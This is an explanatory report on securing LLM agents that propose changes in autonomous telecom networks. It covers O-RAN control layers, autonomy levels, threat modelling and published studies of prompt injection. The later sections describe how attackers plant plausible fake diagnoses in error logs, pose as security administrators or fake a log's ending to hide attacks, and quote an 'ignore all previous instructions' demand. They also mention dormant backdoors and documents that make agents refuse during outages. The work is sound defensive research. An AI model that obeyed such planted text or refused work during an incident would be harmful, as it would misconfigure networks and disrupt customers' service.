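# Securing generative AI that makes decisions in autonomous telecommunications networks

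## How generative models make decisions in a telecom network

An autonomous telecommunications network monitors itself, diagnoses faults, chooses a response and carries it out, with people doing less of the work at each stage. Operators have pursued this for decades with scripts, control software and statistical models. They are now adding generative models, mostly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce text, including plans, commands and device configuration. An LLM connected to an operator's control systems can read a fault report and draft a repair, but its mistaken or manipulated output can also change settings on equipment that carries emergency calls.

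Operators take that risk mainly because of volume. A large operator manages equipment from several vendors across millions of cells and service configurations, and this equipment raises more alarms in a day than control room staff can usefully read, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026).

### The network and its control layers

A phone connects by radio to a base station, which covers one or more areas called cells. The base stations and their related equipment make up the radio access network (RAN). A transport network of fibre, microwave links and routers carries traffic from the RAN to the core network, where the operator's systems authenticate subscribers, track each phone's location, set up data sessions and pass traffic on to the internet. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) adds edge and cloud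 platforms as a separate domain because they host applications close to users. Management systems span all these domains. They collect telemetry (the measurements, logs, alarms and traces that the network reports about itself), record how the operator has configured each element, and send out changes.

Every domain has interfaces that an agent with access can use to change the network. In the transport network, a central controller computes routes and accepts routing instructions from other programs. Edge platforms accept a description of the desired state and then start, move or stop workloads to match it. The core has an exposure function, which is a guarded entry point for outside software.

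The RAN comes first in operators' plans for autonomous operation, according to a March 2026 report by TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers (summarised in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, 2026). Much of the research on AI control of the RAN assumes O-RAN, an open architecture in which software from different suppliers controls the radio network through standard interfaces. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how O-RAN splits a base station into a radio unit at the cell site, a distributed unit that handles the more time-critical processing, and a centralised unit that manages connections. Two controllers above these units host control applications from the operator or third parties.

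| Application | Where it runs | Time scale of its control loop | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| rApp | Non-real-time controller, inside the management layer | Over 1 second | Uses network-wide and historical data to optimise, set policy and manage the training of models |
| xApp | Near-real-time controller | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Uses fresh measurements to steer radio resources |
| dApp | On or near the distributed and centralised units | Under 10 milliseconds | Handles very local, delay-sensitive control; so far a research proposal |

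The O1 interface links the management layer to the network elements and carries measurements up and configuration down. The A1 interface carries policy from the non-real-time controller to the near-real-time one. The E2 interface connects the near-real-time controller to the distributed and centralised units, so xApps receive measurements and send commands over it.

An LLM that reads several documents and queries several systems takes seconds or minutes to finish, so it belongs among the rApps or higher in the management systems. Its output can still affect the faster control loops. If an LLM drafts a policy and the non-real-time controller sends it over A1, an xApp may apply that policy many times a second, long after the LLM has finished.

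### From scripts and predictive models to agents

*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of network control into three eras. In the first, engineers wrote scripts that specified a condition and the action to take when it held. This made routine work repeatable, but only as far as people could write, audit and maintain the rules. In the second era, of programmable and data-driven control, operators centralised control in software and trained models to forecast traffic, spot anomalies or tune the radio network, usually within a single domain. In the third, LLMs add the ability to interpret a request in ordinary language, combine evidence from logs, manuals and past incidents, and put together a sequence of steps.

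For security, the practical difference between predictive models and LLMs is the range of their inputs and outputs. A predictive model might take a fixed set of measurements and return the probability that a cell will be congested in an hour. It can be wrong, and an attacker can feed it false measurements, but it can't write an unanticipated command. An LLM can take any text as input and produce any text as output, and the software around it limits what effect that output has.

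That software and the model together make up an agent, a system in which an LLM chooses and calls tools over one or more steps to complete a task. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a function, such as reading logs or changing a setting. Ordinary code then runs the function and returns the result. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI*, a supplier's account, calls the control loop around the model a "harness". The harness takes in the goal, keeps track of the session and manages access to tools and further context.

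Agents often rely on retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the task and adds them to the model's input. In a telecom network, these documents include runbooks, which are written procedures for diagnosing or fixing known problems. The agent's goal may be an intent, a statement of what the operator wants from the network that leaves out the steps to achieve it. Ameur and colleagues give the example of a request for a new service with a guaranteed throughput of 1 gigabit per second, which software must translate into settings for the RAN, transport, core and edge.

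Retrieval and telemetry also expose the model to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the model reads during normal operation. An LLM receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a trouble ticket can influence it much as a sentence from the operator would.

Agents more often work alongside older automation than replace it. An anomaly detector may raise the alarm that starts an agent's work, and an xApp may carry out the resulting policy. In the recent systems and prototypes that Zhang and colleagues survey, the LLM helps assemble evidence and draft changes, while controllers, authorisation checks and change-management procedures still govern execution. Zhang and colleagues base their own reference architecture on this separation between proposing a change and executing it. An assessor has to check whether each operator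 has actually built the separation.

### One decision, step by step

The zero-touch management standard from ETSI, a European standards body, describes automated repair as a loop of detecting a problem, finding its cause and resolving it. When an agent is involved, it helps to split the loop further into observing, diagnosing, proposing, checking, executing and verifying, because different software may perform each step with different permissions.

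In a hypothetical case, an alarm signals congestion in a cluster of 40 cells early one evening. The operator has set up an agent that may read telemetry, search runbooks, open a ticket or propose a change to radio settings, but the agent has no tool to apply that change.

The agent first requests telemetry on how heavily loaded the 40 cells and their neighbours are, how many phones each cell serves, and how many connections fail. Suppose the telemetry shows load rising across the whole cluster for half an hour while several neighbouring cells have spare capacity.

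It then searches the runbooks for these symptoms and retrieves a passage listing possible causes, including a large crowd, a failed nearby site whose phones have moved onto the cluster, and a badly chosen handover setting. (Handover is the transfer of a phone from one cell to another as the phone moves or conditions change.) Further queries find no failed site or recent configuration change, so the agent diagnoses a crowd. This diagnosis is text that fits the evidence in the model's input, so if a telemetry feed is stale or the runbook is out of date, it may be wrong and still read just as well.

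The proposal is more tightly structured than the diagnosis. It names the cells, the setting, the old and new values, how long the change should last and the expected effect. In this case, the agent proposes lowering the threshold for handing phones over to the neighbouring cells for the next three hours. It files the proposal with a ticket.

A policy gate, which is deterministic software outside the model, allows or blocks each proposed tool call. It can check that the cells fall within the agent's remit, that the new value is in the range engineers permit, and that an approved change request exists. The operator may also test the change on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, and may require an engineer's approval. NVIDIA recommends explicit approval thresholds in higher-risk domains, so that people review a proposal before it reaches the live network.

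If the change passes, the management system uses its own credentials to write the new values over the O1 interface, perhaps on a few cells at first. A verification step then compares new telemetry with the expected effect. Load in the 40 cells should fall, and the neighbouring cells should not become congested. If either test fails, software restores the old values recorded in the proposal.

A runbook covered the congestion in this case, so an engineer could check the agent's proposal relatively easily by comparing it with the written procedure. NVIDIA distinguishes such known problems from those that match no earlier case. For the latter, it envisages agents that investigate across several systems and rank alternative plans. A reviewer then has no established procedure for checking the proposal and must rely more on simulation and the ability to undo the change.

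### Security automation

Operators can use the same loop to respond to attacks on the network. A security team receives alerts from firewalls, login records and the core network. Ameur and colleagues note that the core network contains an analytics function that can flag abnormal traffic. An agent can triage these alerts, sorting them by urgency and discarding false alarms, and can propose or trigger a response.

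Suppose several hundred cameras on the same network start sending data to an unfamiliar address. The agent collects the device records, looks for similar incidents and concludes that someone has probably taken over the cameras. It proposes to isolate them by ending their data sessions or confining them to a restricted part of the network. The gate checks how many devices the action would cut off and whether any belong to a protected group, such as hospital equipment. After execution, telemetry should show that the suspicious traffic has stopped and that other customers' devices remain connected.

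Two things make this use harder to secure than the congestion case. First, an attacker may have written part of what the agent reads, since log entries and device names can contain text the attacker chose. Second, waiting for an engineer gives an intruder longer to act, but isolating devices without waiting cuts off customers within seconds if the diagnosis is wrong.

### Autonomy levels 0 to 5

The industry rates how autonomously a network runs on a six-level scale. Operators usually cite TM Forum's version. 3GPP, which standardises mobile networks, has a closely related one. Its *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* sets out who performs each of five tasks at each level. In its table, "awareness" means knowing what is happening in the network, and "shared" means that people and the system do the task together.

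| Level | TM Forum's description | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Assisted | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2 | Partially autonomous | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3 | Conditionally autonomous | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
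| 4 | Highly autonomous | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | System | System | System | System | System |

For the 40 cells, Level 2 means that an engineer decides on the new handover settings and software applies them. At Level 3, the engineer and the system share the decision. At Level 4, the engineer states a goal, such as keeping video calls usable in that district, and the system does the rest. Under a 3GPP rule that covers every level, a decision reviewed by a human prevails over a conflicting one generated by the system.

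Webb and Bushaus (2024), in the TM Forum report *Autonomous networks*, draw the line between automation and autonomy roughly at the step from Level 3 to Level 4, which they call a significant leap. Automation follows predefined rules, while an autonomous system makes its own decisions. The scale does not require an LLM, so a well-engineered optimiser could reach Level 4 without one. The scale records whether people or systems do the work, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the degree of automation is an unreliable guide to whether a system can be trusted to change a network.

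TM Forum's definition limits Level 4 to selected scenarios, and only Level 5 covers all of them, as Telecoms Tech News explains. A scenario is one kind of operation in one network domain, such as fault management in the RAN. An operator can therefore hold a Level 4 rating for one scenario while running most of its network at Level 2.

### Where operators stand in late 2026

TM Forum's March 2026 report puts most operators between Levels 2 and 3. In its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% said their company operated at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. NVIDIA also puts network operations between Levels 2 and 3. Its late 2025 survey, reported in Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence drives autonomous networks, customer service gains*, found 88% of organisations at Levels 1 to 3, though only about a quarter of respondents were operators.

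Other estimates are lower. In *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, Bain, a consultancy that works with TM Forum on this measurement, places most operators at Levels 1 to 2 when all domains and applications are counted. An Accenture study cited by Fierce Network found 79% at Level 0 or 1. Part of the gap probably comes from scope, since operators tend to assess the scenarios they have worked on hardest. Part also comes from TM Forum's evaluation tool, which TM Forum itself found too subjective and high-level and is revising. "Levels 2 to 3" fairly describes what the industry reports about itself, but it may be generous for networks as a whole.

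Average scores also varied by task in the self-assessments that Bain analysed. Energy efficiency, service assurance and network optimisation each averaged 3.9, though the network optimisation figure comes from a small sample. Change management, which covers adjustments to equipment and configuration from service provisioning to upgrades, averaged 1.9.

The evidence for Level 4 claims varies in strength. Until 2025 an operator could only score itself, using TM Forum's evaluation tool. TM Forum (2025) then launched an independently audited validation, and the Danish network company TDC NET, working with the supplier Ericsson, became the first to be validated at Level 4, for saving energy in the RAN. At its Innovate Asia event later that year, TM Forum (2025) awarded 35 certificates to 21 operator networks. By June 2026 it had published a count of 40 validations for 17 operators. These figures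 are hard to reconcile unless the two announcements counted networks and operators differently.

An operator can be certified below Level 4. Bain's list of validated scores includes 3.8 for the Thai operator AIS in RAN fault management and 3.6 for Saudi Arabia's STC in its IP network. TelecomTV's *Thai telco True boasts level 4 automation* reports that another Thai operator, True Corp., received 4.0 for two processes, the highest score any operator had reached at the time.

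Two validations from 2026 show how narrow the scope can be. In June, Australia's NBN Co and Ericsson obtained a 4.0 for service assurance in fixed wireless. The task was to manage atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades the service. Ericsson says an AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause and carries out a fix with automatic rollback, without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) reports that Malaysia's Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB) followed with a Level 4 validation for three of five categories of RAN fault. DNB says these three account for 98% of its daily incidents, but TM Forum lists the validation as partial.

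Most of these audits examine evidence that the operator submits. In March 2026, TM Forum (2026) announced a partnership with CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, to add tests on live networks for operators in China.

Company claims warrant more caution. Telefónica reported 12 "fully operational" Level 4 use cases in Spain, Germany and Brazil at the end of 2025, according to TelecomTV's *Telefónica advances autonomous network plan, activates edge sites* (2026). When the company announced its first two, one of its directors said that they had reached Level 4 based on the self-evaluation tool. T-Mobile US's chief technology officer says that the company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, but such adjustments do not require a generative model.

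Generative AI is less widespread in network operations than talk of Level 4 implies. TM Forum's March report found that about 32% of operators had introduced it in their network operations. A GSMA Intelligence study, summarised in RCR Wireless News' *Five insights from GSMA Intelligence’s new report on AI-era assurance* (2026), found that about 80% of operators used AI of some kind for analytics but only 39% had closed-loop automation, in which software acts on the results. Agents mostly analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* describes unattended execution as a longer-term ambition. Philippe Ensarguet of Orange outlines a similar progression in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), from assisting people to recommending actions, then acting within set boundaries, and eventually coordinating work across domains.

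The research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 operators and found that none, even the more advanced ones, had removed human review of unusual cases, Telecoms Tech News reports. At a typical operator today, the agent watching the 40 cells would send its proposal to an engineer, who would decide what to do with it.

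## Mapping what an attacker can reach

The engineer who receives that proposal relies on information from other people and systems, including telemetry, a runbook, a ticket and the agent's own summary. Threat modelling means working out who could falsify each of these and what would happen to the network if they did.

Mapping what an attacker can reach covers more ground for an agent than for ordinary software, because an agent already has access to tools and reads text from many places. Without an agent, an outsider who wants to change a radio setting usually has to steal a password or break into a controller. An attacker who can influence an authorised agent does not need to break into the tool, which Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) describe as a confused-deputy problem in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. An inventory of servers and logins would miss, for example,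 a customer complaint form whose text ends up in a ticket that the agent reads.

### A procedure for threat modelling

1. List the assets, meaning the things whose loss or falsification would harm the operator or its customers.
2. Trace one decision from the first measurement to the final setting, noting every component and document that contributes to it.
3. At each step, ask who can write there.
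4. Rate the harm that would follow if the input at that step were false.

For the first step, Bilal and colleagues name three main assets besides the secrets in logs and tickets: an accurate picture of what is happening in the system, control over what changes and why, and the ability of on-call staff to keep diagnosing and acting. An attacker can damage the last of these without changing any settings, by making the agent refuse to work during an outage. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, the industry body that writes the O-RAN specifications, also counts trained models, their predictions and A1 policies among the assets at risk in version 5 of its *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025). A telecom operator should add emergency calling and subscribers' location data.

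The third step has to include indirect writers. Even if only the core network has permission to write to its log, a customer can add text to it by choosing a device name that the core network copies in.

For the fourth step, the O-RAN ALLIANCE combines ratings of severity and likelihood in a matrix. Likelihood is hard to estimate for agents, because Bilal and colleagues found few security evaluations in network or IT operations, and most of the evidence they cite comes from general-purpose agents. It is safer to assume that anyone who can write to a step may one day write something false there, and to rank the steps by the harm that could result. This fits O-RAN's zero-trust security design, which assumes that an adversary can always be inside the network. Useful measures of harm are how many customers would lose service, whether emergency calls would fail, how long the problem could go unnoticed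 and whether software could undo it.

### Three parts of the attack surface

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it. For a network agent, it helps to divide these points by their role in a decision.

Data sources, including telemetry, tickets, runbooks and any other documents the agent retrieves, supply the evidence about a particular case. Mayhoub and colleagues point out that agents in O-RAN need a wider mix of inputs than numerical models do, including logs, written policies, standards and records of past decisions. Each additional input has its own set of people or systems that can write to it.

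Decision logic determines how the agent turns that evidence into a proposal. It consists of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its prompts, its memory of earlier work, messages from other agents, and descriptions of what each tool does. A corrupted prompt or model can spoil every decision until someone notices, while a false ticket may spoil only one.

Policy enforcement determines whether a proposal takes effect. It covers permissions, approval records, credentials and guardrails (filters that block certain inputs or outputs). An attacker who controls policy enforcement can let a bad proposal reach the network, whatever its source.

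Careless design can let an attacker cross from one part of the system to another. When an agent saves its summary of a customer's ticket to memory, the customer's words enter its decision logic. If the operator stores approvals as comments in a ticketing system that the agent can edit, policy enforcement depends on a data source. The remedy is to keep trusted metadata, meaning authorisation facts such as an approved change request, where neither the attacker nor the model can write.

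Bilal and colleagues instead divide the system by trust into four zones: untrusted inputs such as tickets and log lines, semi-trusted stores such as internal runbooks, privileged tools, and verification and governance. Separating tickets from runbooks is useful because staff tend to trust a runbook even after it has gone stale or someone has tampered with it. However, none of the zones contains the model's weights, prompts or memory, so an assessor has to add this decision logic separately.

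### Where attackers can stand

A subscriber can reach the agent through a logged device name, and an outside host can do so through logged text that it sent to a public-facing server. Neither needs an account on the operator's systems. Phones also supply radio measurements.

An attacker who controls enough devices can cause harm even through accurate data. The O-RAN ALLIANCE describes malware that makes all the infected devices in an area reboot at once, which overloads the RAN. If this happened in the 40 cells, the telemetry would correctly show a surge, but the agent might wrongly attribute it to a crowd. Checking that the measurements were genuine wouldn't reveal the mistake.

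A malicious xApp is already inside the RAN's control system. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) assumes that an attacker's xApp can read and write the shared data layer, a database that applications on the near-real-time controller share. It assumes this partly because a study by the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group pointed to a lack of robust authentication or authorisation for such databases. An agent that uses figures from this layer, directly or through another application, is exposed to whatever the xApp wrote there. A malicious rApp works in the management layer, closer to the agent. O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) requires vendors to sign applications and the management layer to validate the signatures. A valid signature identifies the vendor but does not show that the application is harmless.

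Suppliers provide the model, the software libraries around it, the tools and the network equipment. Ericsson's *Securing AI in mobile networks* notes that agents add a supply-chain risk because they can load components while running. An operator may therefore approve one version of a tool and later run another.

Insiders include engineers, contractors and administrators who can edit a runbook, widen a permission or approve a change. Some of them can write to all three parts of the attack surface, which is a reason not to let the same person control both the agent's instructions and its limits.

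A compromised agent can send false findings to other agents or use credentials inherited from them. Ericsson calls agents the new "insiders" and relays advice to include them in the operator's existing insider-threat programme. Even without an attacker, an agent can exceed its authority by misreading its task or choosing an action nobody intended.

### The 40-cell decision as a threat model

In the earlier example, the agent concludes that a crowd has gathered and proposes lowering the handover threshold in 40 congested cells for three hours. The table below applies the procedure to that decision.

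| Step | Who can write there | Worst result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: load and connection measurements | Phones, base station software, any xApp or rApp with write access to shared data | The agent sees a crowd that does not exist or misses a failed site | Restrict write access; compare independent measurements |
| Observe: alarms, log text and tickets | Subscribers, outside hosts, support staff, other agents | Hidden instructions make the agent target other cells or ignore the fault | Treat the text as untrusted; limit the agent's tools |
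| Diagnose: runbook | Engineers, contractors, anyone who can add to the document store | The agent applies a false "known fix" whenever the symptoms recur | Review and sign documents; record owner and date |
| Diagnose: model, prompt and memory | Model supplier, staff who maintain the agent, authors of text saved to memory | Wrong proposals in many cases, perhaps only when a trigger appears | Verify the model's origin; test each version; restrict what enters memory |
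| Propose: tool descriptions and messages between agents | Tool suppliers, other agents | A correct diagnosis leads to a change in the wrong cells or setting | Fix tool versions; authenticate agents; validate each argument |
| Check: limits, approvals and the summary for the engineer | Policy administrators, and the agent that writes the summary | A dangerous threshold passes as approved | Run a policy gate on trusted metadata; show the engineer the raw evidence |
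| Execute: credentials and the O1 interface | The management system, anyone who steals its credentials | An attacker changes every cell those credentials cover, without using the agent | Narrow, short-lived credentials; authentication at both ends |
| Verify: new telemetry | The same writers as for the first measurements | Congestion in neighbouring cells stays hidden and the change remains | Use a measurement that the diagnosis did not depend on |
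| Reverse: the recorded old values | The agent, if it supplied them in its proposal | The rollback itself installs a harmful value | Read the old values from the configuration store before the change |

Tracing the decision reveals two weaknesses that an inventory of components would probably miss. Telemetry is used first to justify a change and then to check that it worked, so an attacker who can falsify telemetry can fake both the reason and the result. The rollback may also depend on the agent, because software restores the old values that the agent recorded in the proposal. If the agent recorded them wrongly, whether by mistake or under an attacker's influence, the rollback would make a second bad change.

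The table also helps set priorities. More people can write to logs and tickets than to anything else, but this agent has no tool for applying a change. Injected text can therefore produce only a bad proposal for those cells, as long as the checks and credentials are sound. False approvals and stolen credentials do more harm, so an operator with limited time should secure those steps first. The order would differ for an agent that could apply its own changes.

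### Where each type of attack falls

Log text and tickets are the most exposed entry points for *prompt injection*, but runbooks, tool descriptions and messages from other agents can also carry hidden instructions. Ericsson classes prompt injection as an attack on confidentiality or availability, although its definition includes forcing unintended actions. Prompt injection is also an attack on integrity when the targeted agent proposes radio settings.

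*Evasion* uses crafted inputs to make a model behave wrongly, without altering the model. It applies mainly to the first measurements. An xApp might shift load figures just enough for an anomaly detector to overlook a failed site. The altered figures contain no instructions, so a filter that searches text for suspicious commands would miss them.

*Poisoning* contaminates what a model learns from or, in a broader sense, what an agent retrieves. Ericsson defines it as contaminating a model's training data or parameters. Bilal and colleagues also use the term for planting runbook passages that lead to a wrong change. The O-RAN ALLIANCE includes a slower form, in which an attacker manipulates the feedback a deployed model uses to improve. If the operator retrains its model on the recorded results of past changes, false telemetry at the verification step can eventually corrupt the model.

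*Extraction* takes information out of a model. The O-RAN ALLIANCE distinguishes model stealing, which copies a model; model inversion, which reconstructs training data from its outputs; and membership inference, which tests whether the training data included a particular person or group. None of the three requires write access to the model, so the assessor also has to ask who can query it and read its answers. Extraction can lead to other attacks, since an attacker can use a stolen copy to work out evasion inputs in private.

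*A supply-chain attack* arrives through something the operator obtained from outside, such as the model, the tool descriptions or the software that executes a change. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's examples include third-party libraries, maintenance interfaces and the processors that run the model. They also include a backdoor that stays dormant until a particular input activates it, so ordinary acceptance tests may not trigger it.

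### Checking the result against published lists

A table built this way includes only what its makers thought of, so an operator should compare it with published analyses. Three are particularly useful, though each leaves out some of what a telecom operator needs.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's analysis gives the most detail on the radio network. It covers the open interfaces, the cloud platform, the management layer and physical attacks, and links each threat to the assets it affects. The AI threats it lists include output manipulation, in which false model output changes a configuration or policy so that some subscribers receive worse service than others.

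The corresponding security requirements mostly protect a trained model and its data. In the O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 summary, the entries for AI include model integrity, secure data sourcing, poisoning prevention and adversarial training (training on deliberately misleading inputs). The summary doesn't mention prompt injection or an agent's tool calls, and its other requirements don't cover them either. Encryption and authentication on A1 and O1 stop outsiders from forging or altering messages, and log protection keeps stored entries intact. These measures don't help when a legitimate component accurately records a hostile device name and sends it over a secure connection.

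The analysis also covers O-RAN components but not the operator's transport network, ticketing system or runbook store, which it leaves to other assessments. Ericsson's *Securing an open AI-driven mobile network* argues that operators can extend the O-RAN requirements for AI to other parts of a mobile network. Operators should check which version of the analysis they have, because ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) reproduces version 3, while the O-RAN ALLIANCE reached version 8 in February 2026 and plans to update the risk ratings this year.

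The best-known list for the agent itself is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an open community that publishes security guidance. OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 contributors for the 2026 edition, which appeared in December 2025. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the project's leaders, explains the ten entries in *Agentic Security*. The last column of the table below relates them to the 40-cell decision.

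| OWASP entry | Meaning | Step most affected |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text the agent reads replaces its goal with an attacker's | Observe, diagnose |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools in a harmful way or order | Propose |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits more access than its task needs | Execute |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside model, tool, prompt or agent brings in malicious behaviour | Diagnose, propose |
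| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Execute |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory or retrieved documents steers later decisions | Diagnose |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Propose |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One false output spreads through agents that act on each other's results | Every step |
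| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident but false explanation persuades a person to approve | Check |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or malfunctioning agent departs from its purpose | Every step |

Cascading failures deserve particular attention in security automation. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert and isolate parts of the network, causing an outage without any intruder.

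OWASP wrote the agentic list for every industry, so it has no entry for false radio measurements. The closest entry is memory and context poisoning, but its examples concern text and stored knowledge. The list also doesn't cover cases where an agent's slow decision feeds a fast control loop, such as an xApp repeatedly applying a bad A1 policy. OWASP (2026) maintains a separate top ten for LLM applications and has mapped the latest edition to the agentic list. An operator needs both lists, but neither helps it estimate how many emergency calls a bad handover setting would affect.

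The matrix by Bilal and colleagues is closer to an operator's daily work. Its six rows cover prompt injection, poisoning of retrieved documents, jamming, telemetry manipulation, tool misuse and data theft. Jamming here means planting documents that make the agent refuse to continue, rather than disrupting radio signals. The refusals slow or stop the handling of an incident. Each row pairs the threat with controls and something an assessor can measure, such as the rate of forbidden tool calls or the time before the agent takes its first useful action.

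The matrix has no row for the model's supply chain, so a model with a dormant backdoor could do well on every test. It also omits malicious rApps and xApps, as well as messages between agents. An operator can use the O-RAN ALLIANCE's analysis to add the supply chain and malicious apps, and OWASP's seventh entry to add messages between agents, but it will have to devise the tests for them itself.

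## Protecting the data the model reads

An attacker can corrupt the data an agent reads by hiding instructions in text or by supplying false measurements. False measurements would mislead an engineer or a conventional optimiser as easily as an LLM. An operator needs separate defences against the two attacks, because a text filter cannot detect false measurements and comparing traffic counters cannot detect hidden instructions.

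Either attack could affect the 40-cell decision. In the first, an outsider sends a request that fails, the software handling it writes the outsider's text into an error log, and the agent retrieves the log while investigating. In the second, someone alters a load figure between the base station and the agent, which may then reason correctly from false data.

### Hidden instructions in telemetry

The most detailed test of the first route comes from general IT operations. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked LLM agents that diagnose and repair faults in online services. Their attacker has no account on the target and knows nothing about the agent. An automated tool, AIOpsDoom, lists the requests the service accepts from the public. It then sends malformed versions with the attacker's text in every field it can change, so that some of the resulting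 error records contain that text. The burst of errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent.

The planted text gives a plausible cause for the errors and a matching repair that leaves the system open to attack. It contains no instruction to abandon the task. The agent was already looking for a cause and a repair, so it can finish its task by accepting the ones in the text.

The researchers used three test applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to get the agent to propose one of three repairs: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a service to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each combination five times, for 180 trials in total, and the attack succeeded in about 90% of them. They counted an attack as successful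 if the agent's final answer matched the attacker's repair, whether or not anyone would have carried it out. Another LLM judged whether the answers matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

Attack success ranged from 97% on the social network to 82% on the booking service, where the attacker's text could enter the telemetry only as part of a web address. Encoding the address often garbled the text. Limiting the fields an outsider can fill therefore helped only slightly.

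The researchers also replaced their text with ten cruder, standard prompt injections, such as a demand to ignore all previous instructions, and tried them on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in about 54% of runs. But Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, which are built to detect prompt injection, flagged none of the plausible repairs, and a research detector called DataSentinel caught only 15%. An agent that rejects obvious injections in an acceptance test may still accept a false diagnosis.

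Human review may not catch the false diagnosis either, because the agents often supported it with accurate details that the attacker had not supplied. For example, they looked up the exact version of the server software and included it.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on cloud logs and error reports containing planted commands. The test software intercepted every command the models issued before it could run. When the prompt allowed the model to fix problems, its first dangerous command was exactly the planted one in 0% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 86% for Llama 3.3 70B, the lowest and highest rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still issued a different dangerous command in 19% of trials, but it issued none on the harmless control logs, so the planted text probably influenced it.

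Commercial products have had the same weakness. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Google's assistant processed instructions hidden in logs that a user asked it to analyse. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an attacker could plant the instructions by altering a header in a web request, and could use them to put a phishing link in the assistant's summary or to query sensitive cloud resources.

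### Logs that mislead a security analyst

Injected text can do damage even when the model has no tools. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) used GPT-4o mini as an assistant to a security team, to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. For each test condition, they generated 200 synthetic logs, 120 of which recorded attacks such as password guessing or malicious database queries. They injected text into those 120 and counted how often the model's output hid or played down the attack.

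The experiment covered four kinds of injection, four ways of handling the logs and three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions. Direct orders to ignore instructions never changed a classification, and text made to look encoded never worked. Injections that claimed the authority of a security administrator were much more successful, as were those that imitated the end of the log followed by an official verdict. The table gives the success rates for these two kinds.

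| Task | Injected text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked fields and a keyword filter | Marked fields and fixed output choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify | False ending | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | False ending | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
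| Recommend | False ending | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Averaged across all conditions, attack success fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed output choices. But against false authority in classification, marking the fields worked better alone than when combined with fixed output choices. The main rates are uncertain by roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so small differences between columns mean little.

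Summaries were the weakest point. With no defence, the false ending made the model omit the attack or describe it mildly, but almost never made it write that an event was harmless. Software that searches summaries for the word "benign" would miss these omissions and mild descriptions, so an operator whose engineers approve actions based on an agent's summary should also show them the original records.

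The study tested one small model on synthetic logs, and its attacker could not adjust the text after seeing the model's answers, so the percentages are a poor guide to other models. The ranking of the tasks is more useful, because any model can leave more out of a summary than out of a fixed label.

### How far the IT results apply to telecom equipment

None of these experiments used telecom equipment, but the same attack route exists in telecom networks because the functions of a 5G core are programs that exchange web-style requests and write ordinary logs. Customer portals and the interfaces that operators offer to outside developers also record failed requests. The position paper *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) lists system logs, interfaces from several vendors and data about users' devices as ways for hostile text to reach a telecom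 agent, but it does not test them.

The success rates probably don't carry over to telecom agents. Much of what a phone sends to a base station is compactly encoded signalling with little room for a sentence, so an attacker would have fewer fields to try than on a website. The IT agents could also run general system commands, whereas the agent in the 40-cell example can only propose a change to radio settings. But telecom agents also read tickets and vendor documents, which have plenty of room for planted text. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests injection against network-operations tools, but its results bear mainly on policy enforcement. An operator should assume that planted text will sometimes succeed and measure how often it does on its own system.

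### False measurements in the radio network

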